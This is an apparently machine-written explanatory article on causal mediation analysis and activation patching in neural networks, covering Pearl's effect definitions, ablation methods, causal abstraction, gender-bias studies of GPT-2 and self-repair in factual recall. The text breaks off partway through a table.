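# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks and their generalisation

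## Total, direct and indirect effects inside a neural network

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed it to study people. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis splits the drug's effect on recovery into the part that passes through the aspirin and the part that does not. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) addressed how to separate these two parts, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gave the definitions that much of the work on neural networks now follows.

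A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so researchers need tools to find it. In mediation analysis, the activations (the intermediate results of the computation) serve as the mediators, like the aspirin in the earlier example. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They changed "nurse" to "man" in a prompt and measured how much of the shift from "she" to "he" passed through particular parts of the network.

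Researchers already had two other ways of studying such models. A probing classifier is a small model that predicts some property, such as the gender of a noun, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. A behavioural test records what a model does on carefully built examples, but it does not show which internal part is responsible. Overwriting an activation and observing the change in output shows how that activation affects the model's behaviour.

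### The network as a causal model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses structural causal models as the formal basis for total, direct and indirect effects. A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, which the model computes. Each endogenous variable has a deterministic function that computes its value from the variables it directly depends on. The model also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it gives the causal graph.

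The intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the function that normally computes Z with the constant z′. This removes the arrows into Z, and everything that depends on Z is recomputed. Observing that Z equals z′ is different, because a hidden cause may have influenced both Z and the outcome.

Causal mediation analysis applies to a neural network almost unchanged. The input is the exogenous variable, the activations and the output are endogenous, and the network's computation graph is the causal graph. To intervene, one stops the computation partway, overwrites some activations, and then runs the rest.

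In medicine, the natural effects that Pearl defined are very hard to measure. To find the indirect effect of a drug, one would have to know how an untreated patient would fare if he took the amount of aspirin he would have taken under treatment. Pearl points out that the only way to learn that amount is to treat the patient, who then no longer belongs in the untreated group. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each subject goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Natural effects rely on "cross-world" counterfactuals, which combine two conditions that never hold at the same time. Naimi et al. (2014) list these counterfactuals, and the independence assumptions they require, among the things that obscure what the effects mean.

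These difficulties don't arise in a neural network, because the same input can be run through it repeatedly, under any intervention, without earlier runs affecting later ones, as Vig and colleagues point out. McGrath and colleagues argue more broadly that the difficulties are almost the reverse of those in ordinary causal analysis. The analyst knows every function exactly and can read every variable at once, but the variables have no labels. Unlike a doctor giving aspirin, the analyst doesn't start out knowing what an activation in the ninth layer represents. The hard part is therefore choosing what to overwrite and what to replace it with, and then interpreting the result, rather than estimating the effect.

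### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts come up constantly. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds two terms to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

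The attention output comes from several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

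Because the layers in this design add their outputs together, we can measure how much each layer contributes to a logit, provided the rescaling factor stays fixed. Only attention carries information between positions, so anything computed at an earlier token must pass through at least one attention head to affect the final prediction.

A component is any internal part of the network that one can read and overwrite. It may be a single neuron (one entry of an activation vector), an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the trade-offs between these choices. The network's architecture already defines neurons and heads, but one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Directions tend to match human concepts better, but finding them requires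 an additional tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

### Pearl's definitions and a worked example

Let x be the base input and x′ the counterfactual input, the altered version that supplies the contrast. Let M(x) be the value of a component on input x, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the output when the network runs on x but the component takes its value from x′. Then:

- The total effect of the input change is Y(x′) − Y(x).
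- The natural direct effect is Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x). The input changes and the mediator keeps its base value.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x). The input stays the same and the mediator takes its counterfactual value.

In practice researchers average each quantity over many pairs of inputs.

The word "natural" distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the mediator at one chosen level for everybody. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. If the doctor keeps his aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the doctor fixes the aspirin at some positive dose, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the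 experimenter cannot block the direct route by holding a variable fixed.

Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient. Then his natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the total effect is a full recovery. He recovers because the treatment and aspirin work in combination, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes the contribution of that combination.

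A small equation shows the same thing with numbers. Let M = X and Y = 2X + 3M + 4XM, and change X from 0 to 1. There are four runs to consider, two ordinary ones and two with M overwritten:

| X | M | Y | What this run is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | base run |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | X changes, M keeps its base value |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | X stays, M takes its counterfactual value |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | counterfactual run |

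The total effect is 9, the natural direct effect is 2 and the natural indirect effect is 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 5, and the remaining 4 comes from the interaction term 4XM, which contributes only when X and M have both changed.

Resetting M to its base value of 0 in the counterfactual run lowers Y from 9 to 2, a loss of 7. This is larger than the gain of 3 from changing M in the base run, because resetting M in the counterfactual run also removes the interaction. The effects sum to the total of 9 if one combines the two directions: 2 + 7 = 9, and likewise 3 + 6 = 9, where 6 is the loss from resetting X while M stays at 1. Pearl proved the general rule that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change (here 3 minus −6).

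So whether the mediator carries 3 or 7 of the 9 depends partly on how we count the interaction. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes this point for a general model with a coefficient for each route and one for the interaction. The interaction can count toward either the indirect or the direct effect, so the split is unique only when the interaction coefficient is zero. That coefficient is always zero in a linear system, but neural networks are not linear, so there is no general reason to expect their direct and indirect effects to sum to the total effect.

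### Noising and denoising

Activation patching is the standard name for overwriting a component with the value it takes on another input. The clean prompt is the input on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is the one on which it does not. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value, to measure how much of the behaviour returns. Noising runs the clean prompt and gives one component its corrupted value, to measure how much of the behaviour disappears. If X = 1 is the clean prompt in the example above, denoising M gives 3 and noising M gives 7.

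*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. If an answer requires two components to be active together, noising either one destroys the answer, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either component is enough by itself, denoising one fully restores the answer, and noising one has no effect because the other still produces it. In this second case the interaction is negative, so the direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total effect. Trained language models show this kind of redundancy, for instance in self-repair, where later components change their output to compensate for a component that an experimenter has removed.

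Noising alone will therefore miss components that have a backup, and denoising alone will miss components that work only in combination with others. Doing both for a single component takes only the four runs in the table. Testing many components takes much more computation, because exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, and scores for single components still don't show how the components combine in larger sets. Approximations based on gradients (the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an activation) are faster, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that they discard the interactions altogether.

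### Two vocabularies for the same experiment

Papers use the same terms for different quantities, a practice that began in the statistical literature. As *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recounts, Robins and Greenland used the terms "pure" and "total" for direct and indirect effects, and Pearl's "natural" later became the popular label. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) defines the natural indirect effect with the exposure switched on, which gives 7 in the example, while Pearl's definition gives 3. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) avoids the ambiguity by adding a subscript for the level at which the other variable is held, so there are two direct effects (2 and 6) and two indirect effects (3 and 7).

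Interpretability researchers inherited this confusion over terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "natural indirect effect" only for the noising direction, where the effect is 7. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an indirect effect that is also 7 and a direct effect that is 6, so the two sum to 13 even though the total effect is 9. All of these are legitimate measurements, but below, "natural indirect effect" means Pearl's quantity, which is 3.

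The larger disagreement is over what counts as the cause. Vig and colleagues treat the change of input as the cause and the component as a mediator that carries its effect, whereas McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause. They define a component's total effect as the change in the output when one overwrites the component and recomputes everything after it. Its direct effect is the change when one overwrites it but keeps all other components at their original values. The table compares the two usages in the case where both apply.

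| | Input change as the cause | Component as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the component | mediator | cause |
| Input to the network | x | x |
| What one overwrites | M, with M(x′) | M, with a replacement value m′ |
| Parts after M | recompute | recompute |
| Formula | Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x) | Y(x, m′) − Y(x) |
| Name | natural indirect effect | total effect of the component |
| Value in the example | 3 | 3, if m′ = M(x′) |

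One paper's indirect effect and another paper's total effect are the same intervention with the same result if and only if the replacement value comes from the counterfactual input.

The word "direct" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. The natural direct effect is the part of an input change's effect that bypasses the component. The direct effect of a component is the part of the component's influence that bypasses all other components. In the example, the natural direct effect is 2, while the direct effect of M is 3 because nothing lies between M and Y. McGrath and colleagues also define an indirect effect of a component, a further quantity computed by leaving the component unchanged and giving the others their altered values. Signs and scales vary as well. Vig and colleagues report proportional changes, and Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched output from the unpatched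 one.

### Ablation

Researchers often want to remove a component's contribution without choosing a particular counterfactual input. This is called ablation, and there are four common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. A third method adds random noise to the activation. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another input drawn at random, so it is a form of activation patching.

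The choice of replacement value changes the measured effect, even in the toy equation. When X = 1, Y is 9, and zero ablation of M lowers Y by 7. Mean ablation replaces M with 0.5, its mean over the two inputs, and lowers Y by 3.5. Resampling lowers Y by 7 or leaves it unchanged, depending on the draw. When X = 0, zero ablation has no effect because M is already 0, which could wrongly suggest that M does not matter. Zero may also be a value that the component never takes in ordinary use. An ablation score is hard to interpret without the replacement value.

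Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Geiger and colleagues note that such tests can show that a model uses some piece of information, but not how it uses it.

### Causal abstraction

Explaining how a network produces its output requires a hypothesis about the algorithm it uses. Causal abstraction is the claim that a simple causal model describes what the network does, with each of the model's variables aligned to a group of network components. To test this claim, researchers intervene on the causal model and the network in matching ways and compare the outputs.

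Geiger and colleagues use a task about shapes as an example. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, and then checks whether they agree. To test a claim that a certain group of neurons stores the first variable, we can run the network on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, and on (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where only the second does. The output is False both times. We then copy the values of those neurons from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network now represents both pairs as not matching, so it should output True.

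This test is demanding because the patched network must output True even though neither input produces True by itself. Geiger and colleagues call the operation an interchange intervention, and propose using "activation patch" as a synonym. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these patches after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. With three shapes and four slots, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base input with a second one. When they set a network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, it passes every test. A trained network usually scores below 100 per cent, and deciding what score is good enough takes judgement. With only two possible outputs, random guessing already gets half of the patches right.

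If both inputs in each patch are the same, the patch does nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy only measures how often the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output for the same input. Only patches between different inputs provide further evidence about the network's internal algorithm.

Mediation analysis is the special case in which the simple model has three variables in a chain, input → mediator → output. The chain has no direct arrow from input to output, so it fits only if the component mediates the whole effect of the input change, meaning the natural direct effect is zero. The toy equation does not fit because X also affects Y directly. Complete mediation is informative when the component is small, since a complete mediator is easy to find if its size is not limited. For example, the entire residual stream after any layer, at all token positions, mediates the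 whole effect because the later layers have no other source of information.

### Two questions about generalisation

Inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data, and this change is called a distribution shift. A common cause of failure under such a shift is reliance on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. A concept of toxicity may have mediated the refusal, or a superficial correlate may have, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If the two nearly always occur together in the training data, measuring accuracy on similar data won't show which one the model relies on. Patching might, using pairs of prompts that differ in toxicity but mention the same group, or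 pairs that mention different groups but are equally toxic. Mueller and colleagues expect a model that relies on toxicity itself to generalise much more robustly.

A good causal explanation of a model does not guarantee that the model will behave well on new inputs. Researchers can test whether the model works on new inputs by measuring its accuracy, but to test whether an explanation found on the old inputs still describes the model, they have to repeat the interventions on the new ones. The two results can differ. A model may get new inputs right by using components that are not in the explanation. It may also keep refusing harmless requests that mention a group, exactly as the explanation predicted, in which case the explanation has generalised but the model has not. McGrath and colleagues note that a researcher can analyse a network as a causal model without assuming that the network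 has learned a causal model of the world. They add that it is still not well understood how far learning such a model accounts for successful generalisation.

A correct measurement may not hold on new inputs, even when the mechanism is unchanged. If new inputs change X from 1 to 2 in the toy equation, the total effect becomes 17, the natural direct effect 6 and the natural indirect effect 7. The mediator's own share rises from a third of the total to about two fifths, and the direct share rises from 22 to 35 per cent. All of this can be predicted from the equation. Someone who had recorded only that M carries a third of the effect would be wrong on the new inputs, and would need to run the patches again to notice.

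## Gender bias in GPT-2: how much of an effect passes through each component

In 2020, Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI had released the year before. The study matters because later researchers adopted its procedure, and because it measured whether the effects of single components add up to the effect of all of them together, a check that many of those researchers skipped. The GPT-2 models are tiny by present standards, and few people now need to know which of their heads carry gender.

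### From "nurse" to "man"

The base input is the prompt "The nurse said that", and GPT-2 predicts the next word. Vig and colleagues call "she" the stereotypical continuation and "he" the anti-stereotypical one. Their outcome measure is the ratio of the two probabilities:

Y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

A ratio below 1 means the model leans towards the stereotype, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it leans neither way. The intervention replaces the profession with a word that is gendered by definition and goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

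| Prompt | P("he") | P("she") | Ratio Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Using the percentages instead of the rounded ratios gives 93.8, so the last digits are imprecise.) Vig and colleagues use a proportional change because the raw ratios vary widely between sentences. After "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" is 3.0 in one sentence template and 55.4 in another.

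Only part of the total effect of 92.6 comes from stereotype. A model with no gender bias about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first prompt. If its ratio for the second were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1, because English speakers refer to a man as "he". A component with a large effect on this measure may therefore carry ordinary information about the word "man" as well as a bias about nurses.

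A component's indirect effect is the proportional change in the ratio when GPT-2 runs on the "nurse" prompt but that component takes its "man" value. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. The direct effect is the proportional change when GPT-2 runs on the "man" prompt but the component keeps its "nurse" value, again from a starting ratio of 0.14.

### The data and the total effects

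The "nurse" prompt comes from Professions, a set that combines 17 templates ("The ... said that", "The ... was fired because") with 169 professions to give 2,873 prompts. Vig and colleagues used this set to study neurons. For attention heads, they adapted two existing collections of sentences containing pronouns, Winobias (160 examples in one part and 130 in another) and Winogender (44 examples). A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". A model that treated the two pronouns alike would score zero, so these prompts measure bias more cleanly than the Professions prompts do.

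| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82M | 6 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
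| GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 48 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The first row is a control, an untrained network of the same design. It shows almost no effect on Professions, so the effect comes from training, not the architecture. Vig and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias column supports this fairly well, but the Professions column doesn't, apart from the jump at the largest model.

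The Winobias and Winogender figures are also higher than they would be on the full data, because Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of the positive ones. This left 87 of 160 Winobias examples for GPT-2 small. On all 160, its effect is 0.115 instead of 0.25, and the distilled model's effect is 0.012 instead of 0.12. The effect still increases with model size when no examples are dropped.

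On Professions, a few kinds of prompt account for most of the average effect. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect is 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. The logarithm of the effect correlates only moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with human ratings of how gendered each profession is.

### How few components it takes

For the heads, Vig and colleagues overwrote the attention weights, which determine how much the last word ("she" or "he") draws on each earlier word. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and on Winobias most of them have almost no indirect effect. The researchers built a small set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the set's joint effect. Overwriting ten heads had as much effect as overwriting all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. In the random network, the effect was not concentrated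 in a few heads.

The strongest heads also differ in which words they attend to. In one example, a head in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another in the same layer to the words just after that candidate, and a head in layer 4 to the anti-stereotypical candidate.

The neurons here are entries of the residual stream at the position of the profession word. Vig and colleagues ranked them by individual effect and overwrote them in batches of 96. Overwriting about 4 per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons matched the effect of overwriting all of them. Of that 4 per cent, 57 per cent lay in the word embedding (the vector with which a token enters the network) or the first layer. This is less surprising than the result for heads, because "nurse" and "man" first differ in the embedding and all later differences come from it.

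Ten heads match the effect of all 144, but the other 134 may still affect the result. Overwriting many of the heads lowers the effect, as does overwriting many of the neurons. The full set therefore includes components with opposing effects, and a well-chosen subset can leave out the ones that lower the effect.

### Do the separate effects add up?

Vig and colleagues summed the indirect effects of the attention heads, each measured alone, and compared the sum with the effect of overwriting all the heads at once. The two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent across the GPT-2 models. They take this to mean that the heads work mostly independently and capture complementary aspects of gender bias.

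The same comparison for neurons, on the Professions prompts, came out very differently:

| | Distil | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate neuron effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Effect of all neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

The neurons' joint effect is 28 times the sum of their individual effects in GPT-2 small and 78 times in GPT-2 XL. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, meaning that the neurons amplify one another. Measuring neurons one at a time and adding up their effects would account for less than 4 per cent of the joint effect in GPT-2 small.

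Part of this gap probably arises because the outcome is a ratio. The model exponentiates its logits to get probabilities, so the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Components that each add a fixed amount to that difference, without interacting, each multiply the ratio by a fixed factor. Suppose that 1,000 such components contribute equally to a joint effect of 112.3. Each one alone would raise the ratio by about 0.47 per cent, and the 1,000 separate effects would sum to 4.7.

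That is near the measured 4.0, but the agreement is partly luck. The published numbers average over very different prompts, and the same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives 5.4, while the measured value is 2.9. Neurons in successive layers also overlap, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. Vig and colleagues found that when a neuron has a strong effect in one layer, the neuron at the same index in the next layer often has a similar effect. We therefore can't tell from the table how much the neurons interact inside the network, though it does show that single-neuron scores on this scale don't predict what a group of neurons will do.

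### When the total equals direct plus indirect

As in the toy equation, the direct and indirect effects of a single component need not sum to the total effect either. But Vig and colleagues found that the two effects did sum to roughly the total for the top heads in GPT-2 small, and for all heads together. In every model except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the heads than around them.

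With x as the base input, x′ as the counterfactual input and M as the component, the sum is exact if

Y(x′) − Y(x′, M(x)) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)

The condition failed in the toy equation, where the left side was 7 and the right side was 3. Statisticians call it a no-interaction condition, and it requires the component to make the same difference whichever sentence the rest of the network is processing. When it holds, adding Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x) to both sides shows that the total effect, Y(x′) − Y(x), equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Dividing each effect by Y(x) and averaging over prompts gives the proportional effects that Vig and colleagues report.

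A transformer isn't guaranteed to meet this condition, so Vig and colleagues checked it by computing both sides for every head on every Winobias example and fitting a straight line. The slope was 1.04, the intercept was 0.00, and the line accounted for 78 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.78). The two sides agree well on average, but individual cases scatter around the line. Vig and colleagues call the result surprising for such a non-linear model.

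The small size of the effects may account for much of the near-additivity for heads on Winobias. If the direct and indirect routes each add to the logarithm of the ratio, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect plus their product. GPT-2 small's total effect on Winobias is 0.25. If the direct and indirect effects are equal, each is 0.118, and their sum of 0.236 is only 6 per cent below the total. On Professions the total is 112.3, so equal effects would each be 9.6, and their sum of about 19 would leave out most of the total. Near-additivity on Winobias therefore gives little reason to expect it on prompts with much larger effects.

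The decomposition holds trivially when the intervention covers all neurons at once. Overwriting every neuron at the profession word, including the embedding, is the same as replacing the word, so the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

### What did not carry over

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on five other models. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 can predict a text word by word, a few heads again carried most of the effect, and the direct effect and the indirect effect through the heads again roughly summed to the total.

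The results for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa were mixed. These are masked language models, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. They have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, so the researchers tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring scheme and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The researchers suspect that the mismatch with GPT-2 comes more from the scoring than from the models. They also report that larger versions of the same model generally have larger total effects, but on Professions the total effect was smaller in the large version of BERT (1.8, against 3.7 for the base version) and in the large version of RoBERTa (1.8, against 29.6).

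The effect through neurons also varies across layers differently in other models than in GPT-2. In GPT-2, it peaks at the embedding and then drops sharply. In most of the other models it declines gradually, and in Transformer-XL it rises through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling theory to explain these differences.

They also tried a gender-neutral version, with "person" in place of the profession and "they" as the pronoun. The effect was much smaller and spread more evenly over the layers, which they took as a sign that GPT-2 had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is weak because "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to other people. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) treats neutral as its own category, with 8,600 sentences each for feminine,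 masculine and neutral.

### Fine-tuning only the located heads

If ten heads carry most of the bias, training only those heads on better data might remove it without changing the rest of the model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They used three methods to find the heads. The first was the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, applied to each head's output. The second was automated circuit discovery, which keeps only the connections between components whose removal changes the result. The third was a mask over the 144 heads, trained to select a small group that changes the pronoun as much as possible and the rest of the output as little as possible. Five heads were in the top ten under all three methods.

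Chintam and colleagues found heads mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the data, because they searched on Professions prompts and the earlier head results came from Winobias and Winogender. The methods also differed, as Chintam and colleagues replaced the output of each head and Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights. Work on other models has not settled where such heads are. According to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), later studies put them in the last third of the layers in GPT-J and Llama and in the last layer of BERT. But *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that the 20 heads whose removal matters most in Llama-7B are spread across all layers.

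Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of GPT-2 small on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The bias scores below give the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs that covers gender stereotypes beyond occupations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Each row for a fine-tuned model shows the average of five training runs.

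| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| 10 random other heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| 10 heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 |
| 10 heads from the trained mask | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

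Fine-tuning only the located heads reduced measured bias by a small but statistically significant amount on CrowS-Pairs and Professions, but the change on Winobias was not significant. The CrowS-Pairs result is the most encouraging, because the researchers had not used those sentences to find the heads, and neither fine-tuning random heads nor the broader interventions improved that score.

On the other two benchmarks, knowing the exact heads helped little. Training the last four attention layers did at least as well on both and raised perplexity slightly less. Ten random heads scored about the same on Winobias as the located ones. Training the located heads raised perplexity by about 17 per cent, and training the random heads raised it by the same amount. Chintam and colleagues describe the damage to language modelling as minimal, but a rise of that size is not negligible, even though it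 is smaller than the 44 per cent rise from training the whole model. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks capture different forms of gender bias, which may sit in different components, and warn that heads found on template sentences may not generalise to other forms.

### From neurons and heads to learned directions

Neurons and heads were natural mediators to start with because researchers can test each one in turn. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 study with popularising this kind of search and explain why many researchers have since moved to other mediators.

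A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets, far too many to test, so researchers use approximate methods such as adding the best component at each step or taking the k strongest. The neuron results above show that taking the k strongest can be badly misleading if one reads the separate scores as shares of a joint effect.

A deeper problem is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and only a few concepts are active at a time. Grouping neurons doesn't solve the problem, because every added neuron brings its own unrelated meanings. Attention heads have a similar problem, because a head outputs a whole vector and usually does more than one job.

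Directions avoid some of this, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers have to learn them from data. To test for a hypothesised variable, they can use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates between two runs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Without a hypothesis, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. People can often name these entries, which are called sparse features. The survey cites a comparison by Marks et al. (2024) in which ablating sparse features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons.

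Learned mediators also have drawbacks. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and it finds its features by correlation, so researchers still have to intervene on them to show that they affect the output. Researchers must also label the features, and may have to retrain the autoencoder after the model is substantially fine-tuned. Even a perfect set of directions could miss concepts that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as points around a circle.

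Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mediator by the purpose of the study. An exhaustive search over heads, neurons or layers may be enough to find out where something happens. Learned subspaces suit testing a definite hypothesis, and sparse features are a good starting point for explaining a behaviour when there is no hypothesis yet. Neurons remain in use, for example in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, which studies neurons in the MLP layers because that approach has worked well for multilingual models. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses coarser units, diagnosing gender bias layer by layer in models that process both images and text.

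The published version of the survey, from March 2026, adds four criteria for a good mediator. The mediator should use as little of the network as possible (sparsity), explain as wide a range of data as possible (generality), affect little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity) and stay true to the original model (faithfulness). Mueller and colleagues note that researchers measure generality less often than faithfulness, because measuring it requires out-of-distribution examples, which they may have to assemble carefully.

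## Why removing a layer can change little: self-repair in factual recall

One way to test whether a layer matters is to remove it and measure how much worse the output gets. McGrath and colleagues did this to a language model completing factual statements, and found that removing a layer often worsened the output by far less than the layer had contributed, because later layers made up for much of the loss. They called this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

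The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with a design based on Chinchilla, an earlier language model from DeepMind. The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". The outcome was the logit of the model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

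### Reading a layer's contribution off the logits

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first uses the additive structure of the residual stream. After the last layer, the stream is a sum of terms c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each attention or MLP layer, plus the original embedding. The model divides this sum by a single number σ, which measures the stream's overall size, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix W. (W combines a learned rescaling with the unembedding matrix, which turns the stream into logits.) Leaving out the embedding, which no ablation changes, we have

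logits = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) W / σ

Now replace one layer's output c with another value c̃, and keep σ and every other layer's output as they were. All the other terms cancel when we subtract the old logits from the new ones, which leaves

direct effect = c̃W / σ − cW / σ

We get cW / σ by passing that layer's output alone through the final step, using the σ from the original run. Under zero ablation, c̃ is 0, so the direct effect is exactly −cW / σ. Under resample ablation, c̃ comes from an unrelated prompt and usually adds little to the answer, so the direct effect is close to −cW / σ. We can therefore measure a layer's direct effect by unembedding its output, without any ablation.

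The derivation holds only if σ stays fixed. In a real ablation, σ changes because it depends on the whole residual stream, so the logits are no longer a sum of separate contributions.

For the second measure, they ran resample ablations with 15 replacement prompts and averaged the results, which gives the layer's total effect.

For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, where little computation remains that could make them differ.

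### Two ways to get a total effect of zero

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how a component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. Let y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f stands for the later layers. They give two rules for f that keep y unchanged when someone sets x to 0. Here is how both work out when u = 3:

| | Self-repair | Erasure |
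|---|---|---|
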